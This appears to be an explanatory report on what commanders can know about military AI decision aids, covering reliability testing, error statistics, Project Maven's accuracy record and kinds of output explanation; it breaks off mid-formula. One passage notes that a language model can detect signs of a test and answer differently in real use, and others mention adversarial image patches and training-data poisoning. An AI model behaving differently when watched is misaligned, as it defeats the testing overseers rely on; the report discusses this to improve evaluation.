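# Does a commander need to know why an AI decision aid gave its answer, or how often and where it fails?

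## What are the three kinds of knowledge a commander can have about a decision aid?

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person a classification, a warning, a summary or a recommended action and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use such aids in logistics, surveillance and the search for targets. The Pentagon began adopting AI nearly a decade ago through Project Maven, and according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, AI is now also used in targeting in China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Developers often emphasise that a person makes the final decision. Ukrainian drone companies, for instance, told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to an operator. But Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, written for the International Committee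 of the Red Cross, argue that the way these systems function makes it harder for people to exercise judgement. How much harder must depend in part on what the person knows about the aid.

Suppose an aid scans drone video, draws a box around each vehicle it classes as military, and attaches a score to the box. It has just boxed a canvas-covered truck under some trees beside a farm, at the edge of a village, with a score of 80%. A commander has a few minutes to approve or refuse a strike on the truck.

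**System understanding** is general knowledge of an aid's inputs, training data, method and purpose. For example, a commander might know that the aid is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and that its makers trained it on aerial photographs of one army's vehicles, most of them taken in summer. The commander might also know that it uses shape, size and heat, but has no access to radio traffic or information about the driver. This knowledge is the same for every box the aid draws, and it can prevent some mistakes. A commander who has it will not read the 80% as a finding about who owns the truck, since none of the aid's inputs bear on ownership.

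Another kind of knowledge is how often the aid is wrong about trucks under trees. Testers can find this out by running the aid on images whose contents they already know and counting its errors separately for open road, woodland, night and so on. The tested conditions, with the error rate found in each, make up the aid's **reliability envelope**. A **failure region** is a set of conditions in which the aid errs much more often than average. If testers saw that the aid often mistakes covered farm trucks under trees for army trucks, this truck is in a failure region, and the commander has good reason to send the drone round for another look.

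Neither answer explains why the aid marked this truck. For that the commander needs a **case-level explanation**, an account of why the aid produced one particular output. It could be the image with shading over the parts that raised the score most. The shading might cover the canvas and the double rear axle. If it also covered the churned mud beside the truck, the commander would probably want to know why mud affected the score.

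### The vocabulary of error

*Accuracy* is the share of all the aid's answers that are right, so it doesn't separate two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a civilian truck that the aid marks as military, and a *missed detection* is a military truck that it leaves unmarked. Two aids can have the same accuracy even if one makes mostly false positives and the other mostly missed detections. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they raise the score a vehicle needs before the aid marks it as military, the aid will mark fewer civilian trucks but miss more military ones. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will choose the cautious setting and accept the missed detections, in line with the rule in the Geneva Conventions' Additional Protocol I that a person whose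 status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

The *base rate* is the proportion of the objects an aid examines that are the kind it is looking for. On a supply road behind a front line, perhaps half the trucks are military, while around a market town hardly any are. Even if the aid treats each truck the same way in both places, the trucks it marks as military will mostly be military on the supply road and may mostly be civilian around the town, because the town has so many civilian trucks that it could mistake for military ones. Accuracy is a misleading measure where the base rate is this low, because a useless aid that never marked anything would still be right about nearly every vehicle in the town.

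*Confidence* is the number that the aid attaches to its own output, here the 80%. *Calibration* is the agreement between that number and what happens, so a well-calibrated aid is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. This agreement isn't guaranteed, because the same computation produces the score and the label, and unfamiliar images can make both wrong at once. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions. After a subtle change, it was right about 25% of the time, with a confidence of 90%.

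A well-calibrated aid can still be unhelpful. If half the trucks on a road are military, an aid that gives every truck a 50% chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Good calibration on average also doesn't protect the commander in the example, because boxes marked 80% may be right 80% of the time overall but far less often under trees. The commander needs to know the aid's calibration for trucks like this one, and can only learn it if testers have measured it.

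### Having one kind without the others

The engineer who designed the aid knows its training data and method in detail, but she may not know how often it errs over a particular valley in November, because nobody has counted its errors there.

A drone operator who has worked with the aid for a year and read the test results can be in the opposite position. He knows that boxes on open roads are nearly always right and that boxes under trees often are not, but he could not say what a neural network is. Most soldiers know most of their equipment this way. Wood remarks that weapons training teaches people when a system will and won't work, and that they don't need to become its designers or repairmen to learn this.

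A person can also have an explanation and nothing else. An analyst who arrived yesterday sees shading over a truck's canvas cover and so learns what drove this output, but does not know whether a canvas cover is a good sign of an army truck or how often the aid is wrong about covered trucks. Software can produce such explanations without access to the aid's inner workings. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, discusses LIME, a program that probes another program from the outside and fits a simple model to its behaviour around one case. Applied to a medical aid, LIME gives the doctor a short list, such as sneeze, headache and no fatigue, as the grounds for a diagnosis of flu. The doctor cannot tell from the list alone how often the aid mistakes something else for flu.

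Having one kind of knowledge does not give a commander the others, so it matters which kind an institution provides. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, expects militaries to favour voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of how a system functions, which this report terms system understanding. A briefing can provide that, but a commander could leave it well informed and still not know the system's error rate for trucks under trees.

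### Two published distinctions

Other writers use different categories. Marijan notes that diplomats and engineers use "transparency" for explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, often without separating them. Arthur Holland Michel tried to clarify two of these terms in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Predictability* is whether people can anticipate what a system will do, and *understandability* is whether they can make sense of how and why it does it. In UNIDIR's 2021 summary, AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand.

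Predictability is closely related to the reliability envelope but covers more. Wood quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is very reliable, its operators cannot foresee its exact actions, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that this is just as true of soldiers sent into the same tunnels, and that the useful question is whether people can predict what the system will do given a certain input. A reliability envelope helps answer that question. The commander cannot use it to predict what the drone will film today, but can use it to find the error rate for any kind of image that testers tried.

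Understandability covers both system understanding and case-level explanation, which is a drawback here because the engineer has one and the new analyst has the other. But the concept does show that understanding belongs to a particular person. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) points out that predictability and understandability vary with the environment and with how much the people involved can grasp. An aid its makers understand well can still be opaque to the commander. The paper adds that after an attack, investigators need to understand why a system behaved as it did, so a case-level explanation may be useful long after the decision.

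Creel's distinction comes from the philosophy of science. Her starting point is physicists who worry about software that discards nearly all the particle collisions their detector records, for reasons that no one can reconstruct. She separates three sorts of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the whole program turns an input into an output.
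- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with the hardware and the input data of that occasion.

Creel holds that a person can have any of these without the others. She illustrates run transparency with a telescope on a high-altitude balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the memory and corrupt the data. The result can be wrong even when the algorithm is sound and the code is correct, and only someone who looks at that particular run will find out why.

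Functional and structural transparency both fall under system understanding. Run transparency is a poor match for the case-level explanation, though the two look similar. A complete record of every multiplication between the drone's image and the 80% would give the commander run transparency without helping the commander understand the answer. Creel similarly argues that a step-by-step trace of a diagnostic program would be useless to doctors. She classes LIME's short list of symptoms as a partial, local form of functional transparency. The commander wants a selection from what happened in the run, in terms a person can weigh.

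Creel does not count a system's error rates as a form of transparency, because anyone can compile them without looking inside the system. She grants that a record of success matters when people evaluate a system, but she disagrees with philosophers who would settle for that record when a program's inner workings are out of reach. She thinks even partial transparency is worth having because it helps people explain results and catch errors. She also warns that insight into single predictions is no substitute for insight into the whole model, so an analyst who approves of the reasons for one prediction has learned little about the next.

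### Can knowledge of failures do the work of an explanation?

Wood says most plainly that knowing when a weapon will function correctly and when it won't, and acting on that, "will suffice for the ethical and legal use of these systems". He wrote this about simple autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home on a radar's emissions. It is easy to explain why such a missile turned towards its target, so his statement is weaker support than it seems for relying on the same knowledge with a neural network that marks trucks. Wood does also argue the point for opaque AI. He thinks explanations of its outputs mainly serve the engineers who build a system or look for its faults. In his view, people in the field do better to train with one system until they can predict its behaviour, because an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the factors behind the output, and they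 don't have time for a full one.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raises a problem for this view in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He asks whether acceptable test results are enough if the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and may later follow the same logic to a disastrous answer. Creel describes an example. Google researchers had a network that recognised dumbbells in photographs, but when they made it generate images of what it had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, the images included forearms. Perhaps its training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without an arm. Tests on similar pictures would not have revealed the problem.

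The truck could be another example of this. If most army trucks in the training photographs stood on churned mud, the aid may have learned to look for mud, and tests on photographs from the same source would show few errors. When tractors churn up the ground around every farm at harvest, the reliability envelope still looks good. Shading over the mud would reveal the problem immediately, provided the shading accurately reflects what the aid did.

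Someone on Wood's side can answer that the testers should have tried muddy farmyards. The farmyards would then be on the list of failure regions, and the commander could manage without the shading. This seems right, so the disagreement becomes whether testers can find the failure regions in advance. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, in Popular Science, gives an example of each case. If testing reveals that a camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. If an infrared sensor takes a cluster of radiators for people, and this never came up in testing, they have no reason to suspect anything until the shooting is over. UNIDIR's summary of a later study by Holland Michel, *Known Unknowns*, describes some failures of autonomous systems as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. If so, a list of failure regions can't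 be complete. An explanation might not catch what the list leaves out, because the commander would have to get the explanation in time and recognise the bad reason in it.

Some people who ask for reasons are not mainly concerned with catching errors. Kovite's *I, Black Box* (2019) begins with the technologist Liz O'Sullivan, who wanted an answer to the question "Why did you kill that person". An error rate, even a very low one, does not seem to answer it. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for a legal requirement that autonomous weapons be explicable, which would rule out some systems and help courts judge the use of the rest. The group points out that civilian law already imposes similar duties towards people harmed by automated data processing. Boothby observes that human decision-makers also err, but that others can usually find out what went wrong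 and learn from it.

Boothby also thinks that commanders may assume that the systems their state issues are lawful, within the limits set out in the accompanying documents. The commander would then have to check whether a truck under trees beside a farm falls within those limits. Wood could accept this as enough, provided the commander also knows from training how the aid behaves in such places. Anyone who shares O'Sullivan's concern would say the commander still has to give an answer about this particular truck.

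## How is a reliability envelope measured, and when does it stop holding?

Before a commander can check a truck against an aid's limits, testers have to find and record those limits. They do this by counting the aid's right and wrong answers. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to get enough examples whose right answers the testers know, and to cope with changes on the battlefield after testing ends.

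### Conditions, cases and errors

Testers start by stating what the aid is for. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues at the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory ask developers to document the expected uses, the operating environment and the misuses they can foresee. By their definition, confidence in a system holds only "within its defined scope". For the truck-recognition aid, the scope might be daylight video from one type of drone and the trucks of one army. Night video and a second army's trucks would then fall outside it.

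The statement should also describe the surroundings. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a lecture on international humanitarian law, Kwik (2026) lists the type of environment, its rate of change, the presence of civilians, enemy activity and links to other systems among the factors that matter. Kwik also questions the claim that a system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, asking what happens if an army uses it in a desert. Presumably there are no civilians there. So the same aid can have an acceptable envelope in one place and a very poor one a short distance away.

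Testers cannot define the scope of some products. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, worry about early demonstrations of language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about countries, proposes plans and sends commands to a drone. They expect operators to use such a tool for tasks that nobody has tested it on.

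Once the scope is clear, testers need footage like the footage the aid will process in service, with a trustworthy label on every vehicle, and they have to keep it separate from the images developers used in training. In an interview with The Wire China about her 2026 book on Project Maven, Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described how hard it is to get good labels. The Maven team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label drone video, but they were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of the project, now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

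Footage also comes in groups of similar frames. Three hundred frames from one flight over one convoy are closer to one test than to three hundred, because whatever caused an error in the first frame will probably cause it in the rest.

Testers also have to decide what counts as an error. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, killing two of the three men inside. The survivor, who lost an arm, told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, though the US military rejected his claim of harm. The detection would count as a success in a test of finding vehicles but, if the survivor is right, as a false positive in a test of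 finding military vehicles.

Suppose testers settled all this for the truck aid and then got the following (invented) results. For each condition, the testers counted missed detections among military trucks and false positives among civilian ones.

| Conditions | Military trucks missed | 95% interval | Civilian trucks marked as military | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, daylight | 40 of 400 | 7–13% | 20 of 400 | 3–8% |
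| Under trees, daylight | 30 of 100 | 21–40% | 25 of 100 | 17–35% |
| Snow, daylight | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

The interval is the range of true error rates that fit the count reasonably well. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 times in 100. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many trucks.

The snow result should worry a commander most. The aid made no false positives there, but it was tested on only ten civilian trucks, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 31%. Whoever publishes this envelope should clear the aid for open roads, list trees as a failure region and forbid its use in snow until someone has collected more footage.

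Probasco and colleagues want users to know which situations the system handles well and which it handles badly. Kapusta and colleagues require plenty of documents but let each programme decide what level of error is acceptable. A programme could therefore follow their process fully and approve an aid that misses a third of its targets, if the people responsible had accepted that risk. A commander who hears that an aid has passed its assurance process still has to ask for its error rates.

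### The rule of three

An aid that makes no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. Testers can work out how high that rate might be with a short calculation.

Call the true error rate *p* and the number of independent tests *n*. The aid gets one test right with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the error rate at which a clean run would be a real surprise, something that happens only 5% of the time:

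(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the aid makes no errors in 300 tests, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three, but they can't justify a stronger claim. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, they would need roughly 475 tests in total, with no further errors.

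That would be manageable for one set of conditions, but four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain and three types of target make 60 combinations, and 300 clean tests in each make 18,000. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the aid makes no errors in any test. Each of the 60 bounds also has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so testers should expect as many as three to be wrong, and they won't know which. If they want 95% confidence in all 60 bounds at once, they need about 42,500 tests.

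Spreading 300 tests across the 60 combinations leaves only five tests for each. If all 300 come back clean, the testers can say that the error rate is below 1% on average over that mix. But for any one combination, five clean tests rule out only error rates above 45%. An aid that got a third of the trucks wrong in fog on wooded hills could still pass.

Kapusta and colleagues concede that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect, and that they may be unable to test all the conditions they can foresee. Testers can merge conditions that they have reason to think alike, or concentrate testing where an error would do the most harm, such as on civilian trucks near villages. They can also fit a statistical model in which snow has the same effect on every terrain, so that footage from snowy fields also counts as evidence about snowy hills. This requires far fewer tests, but the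 model can't represent a case where snow and hills cause trouble only in combination.

### What a mark means on two different roads

A commander needs the base rate as well as the error rates to work out the chance that a marked truck is military.

Take the aid's results on open roads, where it detects 90% of military trucks and wrongly marks 5% of civilian ones. Around the market town, 2% of vehicles are military. Of every 1,000 vehicles, 20 are then military and 980 civilian. The aid marks 18 of the 20 and 49 of the 980, so 67 vehicles carry a mark and 18 of these are military, which is 27%. On the supply road, where half the vehicles are military, it marks 450 military trucks and 25 civilian ones, and 95% of its marks are right. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of marks that are right is

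*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate below 0.1% for 95% of the aid's marks to be right around the town as well. By the rule of three, testers would then need to run the aid on about 3,000 civilian trucks without a false alarm to confirm that rate.

A mark on the truck in the example is less likely to be right, because the truck stands under trees at the edge of a village. With the table's woodland rates of 70% detection and 25% false alarms, and the same 2% base rate, the aid marks 14 military vehicles and 245 civilian ones out of every 1,000 vehicles. About one mark in twenty is right. That figure describes a group of vehicles, and whether it supports any conclusion about a single truck is a separate question.

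Testers cannot supply the base rate, which comes from what people know about the area and can change overnight when a column drives through. Even the false-alarm rate is hard to define when an aid scans open ground, because rocks and shadows can set it off as well as trucks. Counting errors per square kilometre avoids this problem. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. At that rate, it would make 500 false detections across 50 square kilometres. If the same ground held 20 military vehicles and the software found 18 of them, fewer than 4% of its detections would be real.

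### Warnings attached to one output

A reliability envelope describes performance across groups of cases. Engineers also have ways to attach a warning to a single output, and each depends in some way on the same testing.

The simplest method is to make the confidence score match how often the system is right. Testers collect all the outputs with scores near 80%, count how many were right, and repeat this for every other band of scores. If only 60% of the outputs near 80% are right, engineers can correct the scale, often by dividing the network's raw scores by one constant that they choose using images kept out of training. This lowers the confidence of every output without changing their ranking. Checking a single band to within five percentage points takes about 250 outputs, and testers would have to repeat the check for each condition in the envelope.

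Calibration also stops holding when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers calibrated the 80% on a test set in which half the trucks were military. The starting odds there were even, and 80% is odds of four to one, so the image multiplied the odds by four. Around the market town, the starting odds are 1 to 49. If nothing else differs between the test set and the town, the same image raises them to 4 to 49, a probability under 8%, but the screen would still show 80%.

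Another approach is to let the aid decline to answer. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sketches a display for a submarine's periscope. When the software's confidence in its classification is low, a warning appears over the image, and the operator has to help classify the object. In the paper's example, a fishing boat's scores for "military" and "civilian" are too close for a clear decision. Abstention like this reduces errors among the remaining answers, but it leaves the hardest cases to a person who may be short of time. It also relies entirely on the confidence score, so the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program would hardly ever have abstained.

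Software can warn about unfamiliar inputs without a good score. It compares a new image with the training images, using the network's internal measurements, and raises a flag when the new one lies far from all of them. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning because autonomous systems could not tell their users in real time when changes in weather or lighting affected their performance. Under that programme, BAE Systems and MIT built MindfuL, software that audits another machine-learning system. Its first release could detect when that system met an environment it hadn't been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. Another contractor, Charles River Analytics, developed and tested its version on simulated robot navigation. These are the contractors' own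 accounts, and a simulated robot on slippery ground is a very different test from a valley full of farm trucks. No novelty detector can catch errors on inputs that look familiar, such as a farm truck on mud when the aid has learned to look for mud.

The most rigorous of these methods is *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single answer with a list of the answers that engineers cannot rule out at a chosen level of confidence. It works like this:

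1. Engineers take, say, 99 labelled trucks that they did not use in training. For each truck they calculate its strangeness, which is 1 minus the score the aid gave to the correct label. An army truck with a score of 95% for "military" has a strangeness of 0.05.
2. They sort the 99 values and, for 90% confidence, take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new truck, they calculate the strangeness of every possible label and keep each label that comes in at or under the limit.

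The truck beside the farm scores 80% for "military" and 20% for "civilian", so its strangeness is 0.20 if it is military and 0.80 if it is civilian. Both are under 0.85, so the aid displays "military or civilian". The commander learns that the aid's testing can't rule out a civilian truck, which is less clear from the 80% score alone.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new truck with the 99 others by strangeness. If it comes from the same source as they do, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 least strange, in which case the correct label stays on the list. This holds however the network works and however good it is, though a poor aid produces long lists.

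But the guarantee is only about the average. If 80% of the trucks stand on open roads, where the list always contains the right label, and 20% stand under trees, where it does so half the time, the list still contains the right label 90% of the time overall. Engineers can fix this by setting a separate limit for each condition. They can also set one from civilian trucks alone, which ensures that at most about 10% of civilian trucks lose the label "civilian", however few or many civilians are on the road. Each limit needs its own labelled trucks. For 99% confidence, engineers need at least 99 in each group, because with fewer the method has to keep every label on every list.

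The argument also depends on the new truck coming from the same source as the old ones. Engineers can check this for a test set, but in a war they mostly have to assume it.

### Maven's published figures

Project Maven is the best-documented example of that hope failing. Its public accuracy figures are scattered and do not all measure the same thing, but they clearly depend on where the software was used.

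In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East. A week after combat trials began, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless at about the same time and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped them, and once it found a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong. Early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 they identified trees as people.

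The software improved where the team had data. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models then reached 70% in Afghanistan but fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off.

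The most familiar accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven was about 60% accurate overall, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in adverse conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed a good deal since then, so these figures are out of date. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the detections (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dramatic improvement since exercises in 2023 and 2024. The gain it documents from those exercises is in staffing, with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matching one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison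 does not show whether Maven's error rate fell.

Ships are a more recent test. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still far from what anyone would want. Some vessels with the software have only one camera, and a drop of spray on it can interrupt the tracking.

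A commander could hardly have used the 2024 figures, because nobody can work out from an accuracy of 60% how many marked trucks were civilian. Manson says that the team struggled to judge whether its algorithms were better or worse than humans because it had no baseline for humans, and its members also objected to the comparison because software searches far more ground than any analyst could. An aid that finds 60% of the vehicles in video that no one would otherwise have watched is useful, even if an analyst would have found more. But this excuses only the missed detections. Software that searches a hundred times as much ground also makes a hundred times as many false detections, and people have to check those.

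### New ground and a watching enemy

Maven's collapse in the Philippines is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between an aid's test conditions and the conditions in which people use it. Probasco and colleagues give other examples. A model that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. In 2020, models that had been good at predicting shopping and traffic began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. Operators can sometimes see the decline, but Probasco and colleagues warn that they cannot always do so.

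The direct remedy is to collect new data, retrain and test again, which worked in Ukraine. The Maven team collected satellite images of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its vendors retrain the algorithms, and the scores rose again. But this took time, and Manson points out that commanders most want speed from AI in the opening days of a war. It also took a lot of data, since a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

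Somebody has to notice the shift before any of this can start. Kapusta and colleagues recommend *drift monitoring*, which means watching the system's performance, environment and incoming data after it enters service. For the truck aid, software could track the average brightness of the video, the size of the boxes and the spread of confidence scores, and raise an alarm when these move away from their values in the test set. This has the advantage of working without anyone knowing which trucks were really military, but for the same reason it can't detect directly whether the aid is making more mistakes. Snow will trigger the alarm whether or not the error rate has changed. If the enemy starts to move supplies in ordinary farm trucks, the pictures will look the same as before and the alarm won't go off.

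Field sampling measures errors directly. Analysts take a random sample of vehicles that the aid has processed, find out what each one was, and recount the errors. Checking about 150 civilian trucks would give them an 80% chance of noticing that the false-alarm rate had doubled from 5% to 10%. The sample has to include vehicles that the aid left unmarked, because otherwise analysts would never find a missed detection. This is slow where military trucks are rare. Around the market town, they would have to check about 7,500 vehicles to find 150 military ones.

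The analysts also make mistakes. If they are right 84% of the time, as Maven's human comparison group was, their errors could hide the change they are looking for. They would need better evidence than the video, such as a report from a patrol on the ground, but a patrol can't visit a random sample of trucks behind enemy lines.

An enemy makes a measured miss rate less reliable, because testing by sampling assumes that nobody is choosing the cases. If 10% of the military trucks in the tests stood under trees, where the aid misses 30%, and the rest stood on open roads, where it misses 10%, the average miss rate is 12%. Once the enemy learns that the aid does worse under trees and parks every truck there, it misses 30%, even though its software hasn't changed. Camouflage already has a similar effect in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times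 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works well in massive offensives, when the targets are in the open.

An enemy can also attack the software directly. Kapusta and colleagues mention small changes to an image that cause an error, patches on physical objects that do the same, and false data slipped into training. They recommend red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy and look for weaknesses. This helps, but the rule of three does not apply to its results. Three hundred failed attempts do not show that an enemy will succeed less than 1% of the time, because an enemy who finds one trick the red team missed can use it every day.

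Publishing a reliability envelope would show an enemy where the aid fails, so an army has good reason to classify it. But the people who most need this information are the aid's users, and Maven alone has more than 100,000 of them. If that many people know where an aid fails, the enemy will probably find out eventually. An enemy can also learn this by watching which trucks get hit.

### Changes inside the system

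The aid can change even when the battlefield stays the same. If developers retrain a model, adjust a threshold or replace a component, the old error rates describe the previous version. Kapusta and colleagues want armed forces to track which version each unit runs and to reassess a system at regular intervals and after any major change.

Such changes may have nothing to do with performance. Kraus recounts that after Google left Project Maven, another company maintained its algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, the company's language model. Claude powered the language functions of the Maven Smart System, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. According to CSIS, Palantir, which builds the platform,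 describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning that another company's model can take over the same jobs. The new model may make different mistakes, though, and only new tests could establish where it errs.

The easiest retest is to run the new version on the old test images, which already have labels, and compare the two versions truck by truck. The results have to be compared separately for each condition. An update might halve the missed detections on open roads, from 10% to 5%, but raise them under trees from 30% to 45%. With the same mix of trucks, the average would fall from 12% to 9%, yet a commander who had learned how often the aid missed trucks under trees would be relying on out-of-date experience. Old test images also become less useful with reuse. If developers keep choosing between versions on the same set, they gradually end up with one that suits those particular images,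 so testers need new images, which also have to be labelled.

Linking systems creates another problem, because errors in one can carry into the next. The US command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into its Maven deployment in 2024. Image-recognition models label objects in that data, and language models can then search thousands of those detections for patterns over time. If an answer depends on four steps and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right about 81% of the time. Real chains can do better, because a later step may catch an earlier mistake, or worse, because two steps may share a bad source and seem to confirm each other. A summary can also drop the confidence scores, so that twelve detections scored at 55% reach the commander as "twelve military trucks".

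Separate tests of the parts can miss all this. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose safety board checks the mechanics while a security team probes the ordinary software. Both are satisfied, but neither discovers that a doctored image can send the robot into an unsafe manoeuvre. The remedy is to test the whole chain from raw data to final output, but the chain changes whenever any part does. If eight components each get an update every two months, the tested version of the system will be replaced in about a week.

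The last way for an envelope to fail is that the aid behaves differently under test than in use, which can happen without anyone intending it. The trucks on a test range may be cleaner than trucks at the front, and the video may reach the aid without the compression that a radio link adds. Developers who know the test in advance may tune the aid to it. A language model can also detect signs that a question comes from a test, such as a tidy scenario or invented place names, and answer differently when those signs are missing. More testing of the same sort doesn't help, because each new test carries the same signs.

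Testers can instead run the aid on live operational data while withholding its outputs from anyone who could act on them, then compare those outputs with what analysts found out by other means. This removes most signs of a test and keeps developers from preparing for it. The comparison is only as good as the analysts' findings, which are weakest for vehicles that only the aid detected.

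## What can an explanation of one output tell a commander?

A commander who has all these test results still doesn't know why the aid boxed the truck beside the farm. Engineers can attach at least five kinds of explanation to the box. To compare them on one case, suppose the aid also sends each box to a language model, which writes a short assessment. The commander's screen might then show these invented entries.

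| Kind of explanation | What the commander might see for this truck | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Drone video from 14:10 today, camera 40° below the horizon; one radio report from yesterday; nothing else | What information does the output rest on? |
| Heat map | Colour over the canvas, the rear axles and the mud | Which parts of the image raised the score? |
| Counterfactual | Without the canvas cover, the score would be 45% and the truck would carry no mark | What would have to be different for the aid to give another answer? |
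| Written reasoning | "Canvas cover, double rear axle, parked under trees: consistent with a supply unit" | What argument does the language model offer? |
| Internal trace | A quantity inside the network that rises with tyre ruts was high; setting it to zero lowers the score to 50% | What did the network compute on the way to its answer? |

### How engineers produce each kind

Provenance is the simplest to build, because software only has to keep a record as it works. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a chatbot that analyses visits to a shopping website. In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African visitors on phones dropped out between filling a cart and going to the checkout. A reader can't tell whether that is a share of all those visitors or only of the ones who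 filled a cart. The system stores each step of the analysis with its result and links every figure to the steps behind it. By following the link, the reader finds that 67.3% of the visitors filled a cart and 36% reached the checkout, so 31.3% is a share of all of them, and nearly half of those who filled a cart dropped out.

A link like this behind the phrase "twelve military trucks" would show the commander the twelve scores of 55%, or that two reports came from the same camera. It wouldn't explain why the image network gave those scores.

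A heat map gives some information about what affects the score. Grad-CAM, which needs access to the inside of the network, works backwards from the score to find which regions of the network's internal representation of the image would raise the score most if they became slightly stronger. RISE needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It covers random patches of the image, often thousands of times, and records the score each time. A pixel gets a high value if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

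Engineers who want numbers for whole regions can use *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of how to divide winnings among cooperating players. Suppose the truck image has two regions, the vehicle and the ground. The network's score is 10 with both covered, 60 with only the vehicle visible, 40 with only the ground visible, and 80 with both. Uncovering the ground first adds 30 points, and uncovering it after the vehicle adds 20, so the ground's Shapley value is the average, 25. The vehicle's is 45, and together they account for the whole rise from 10 to 80. For *n* regions, the value of region *i* is

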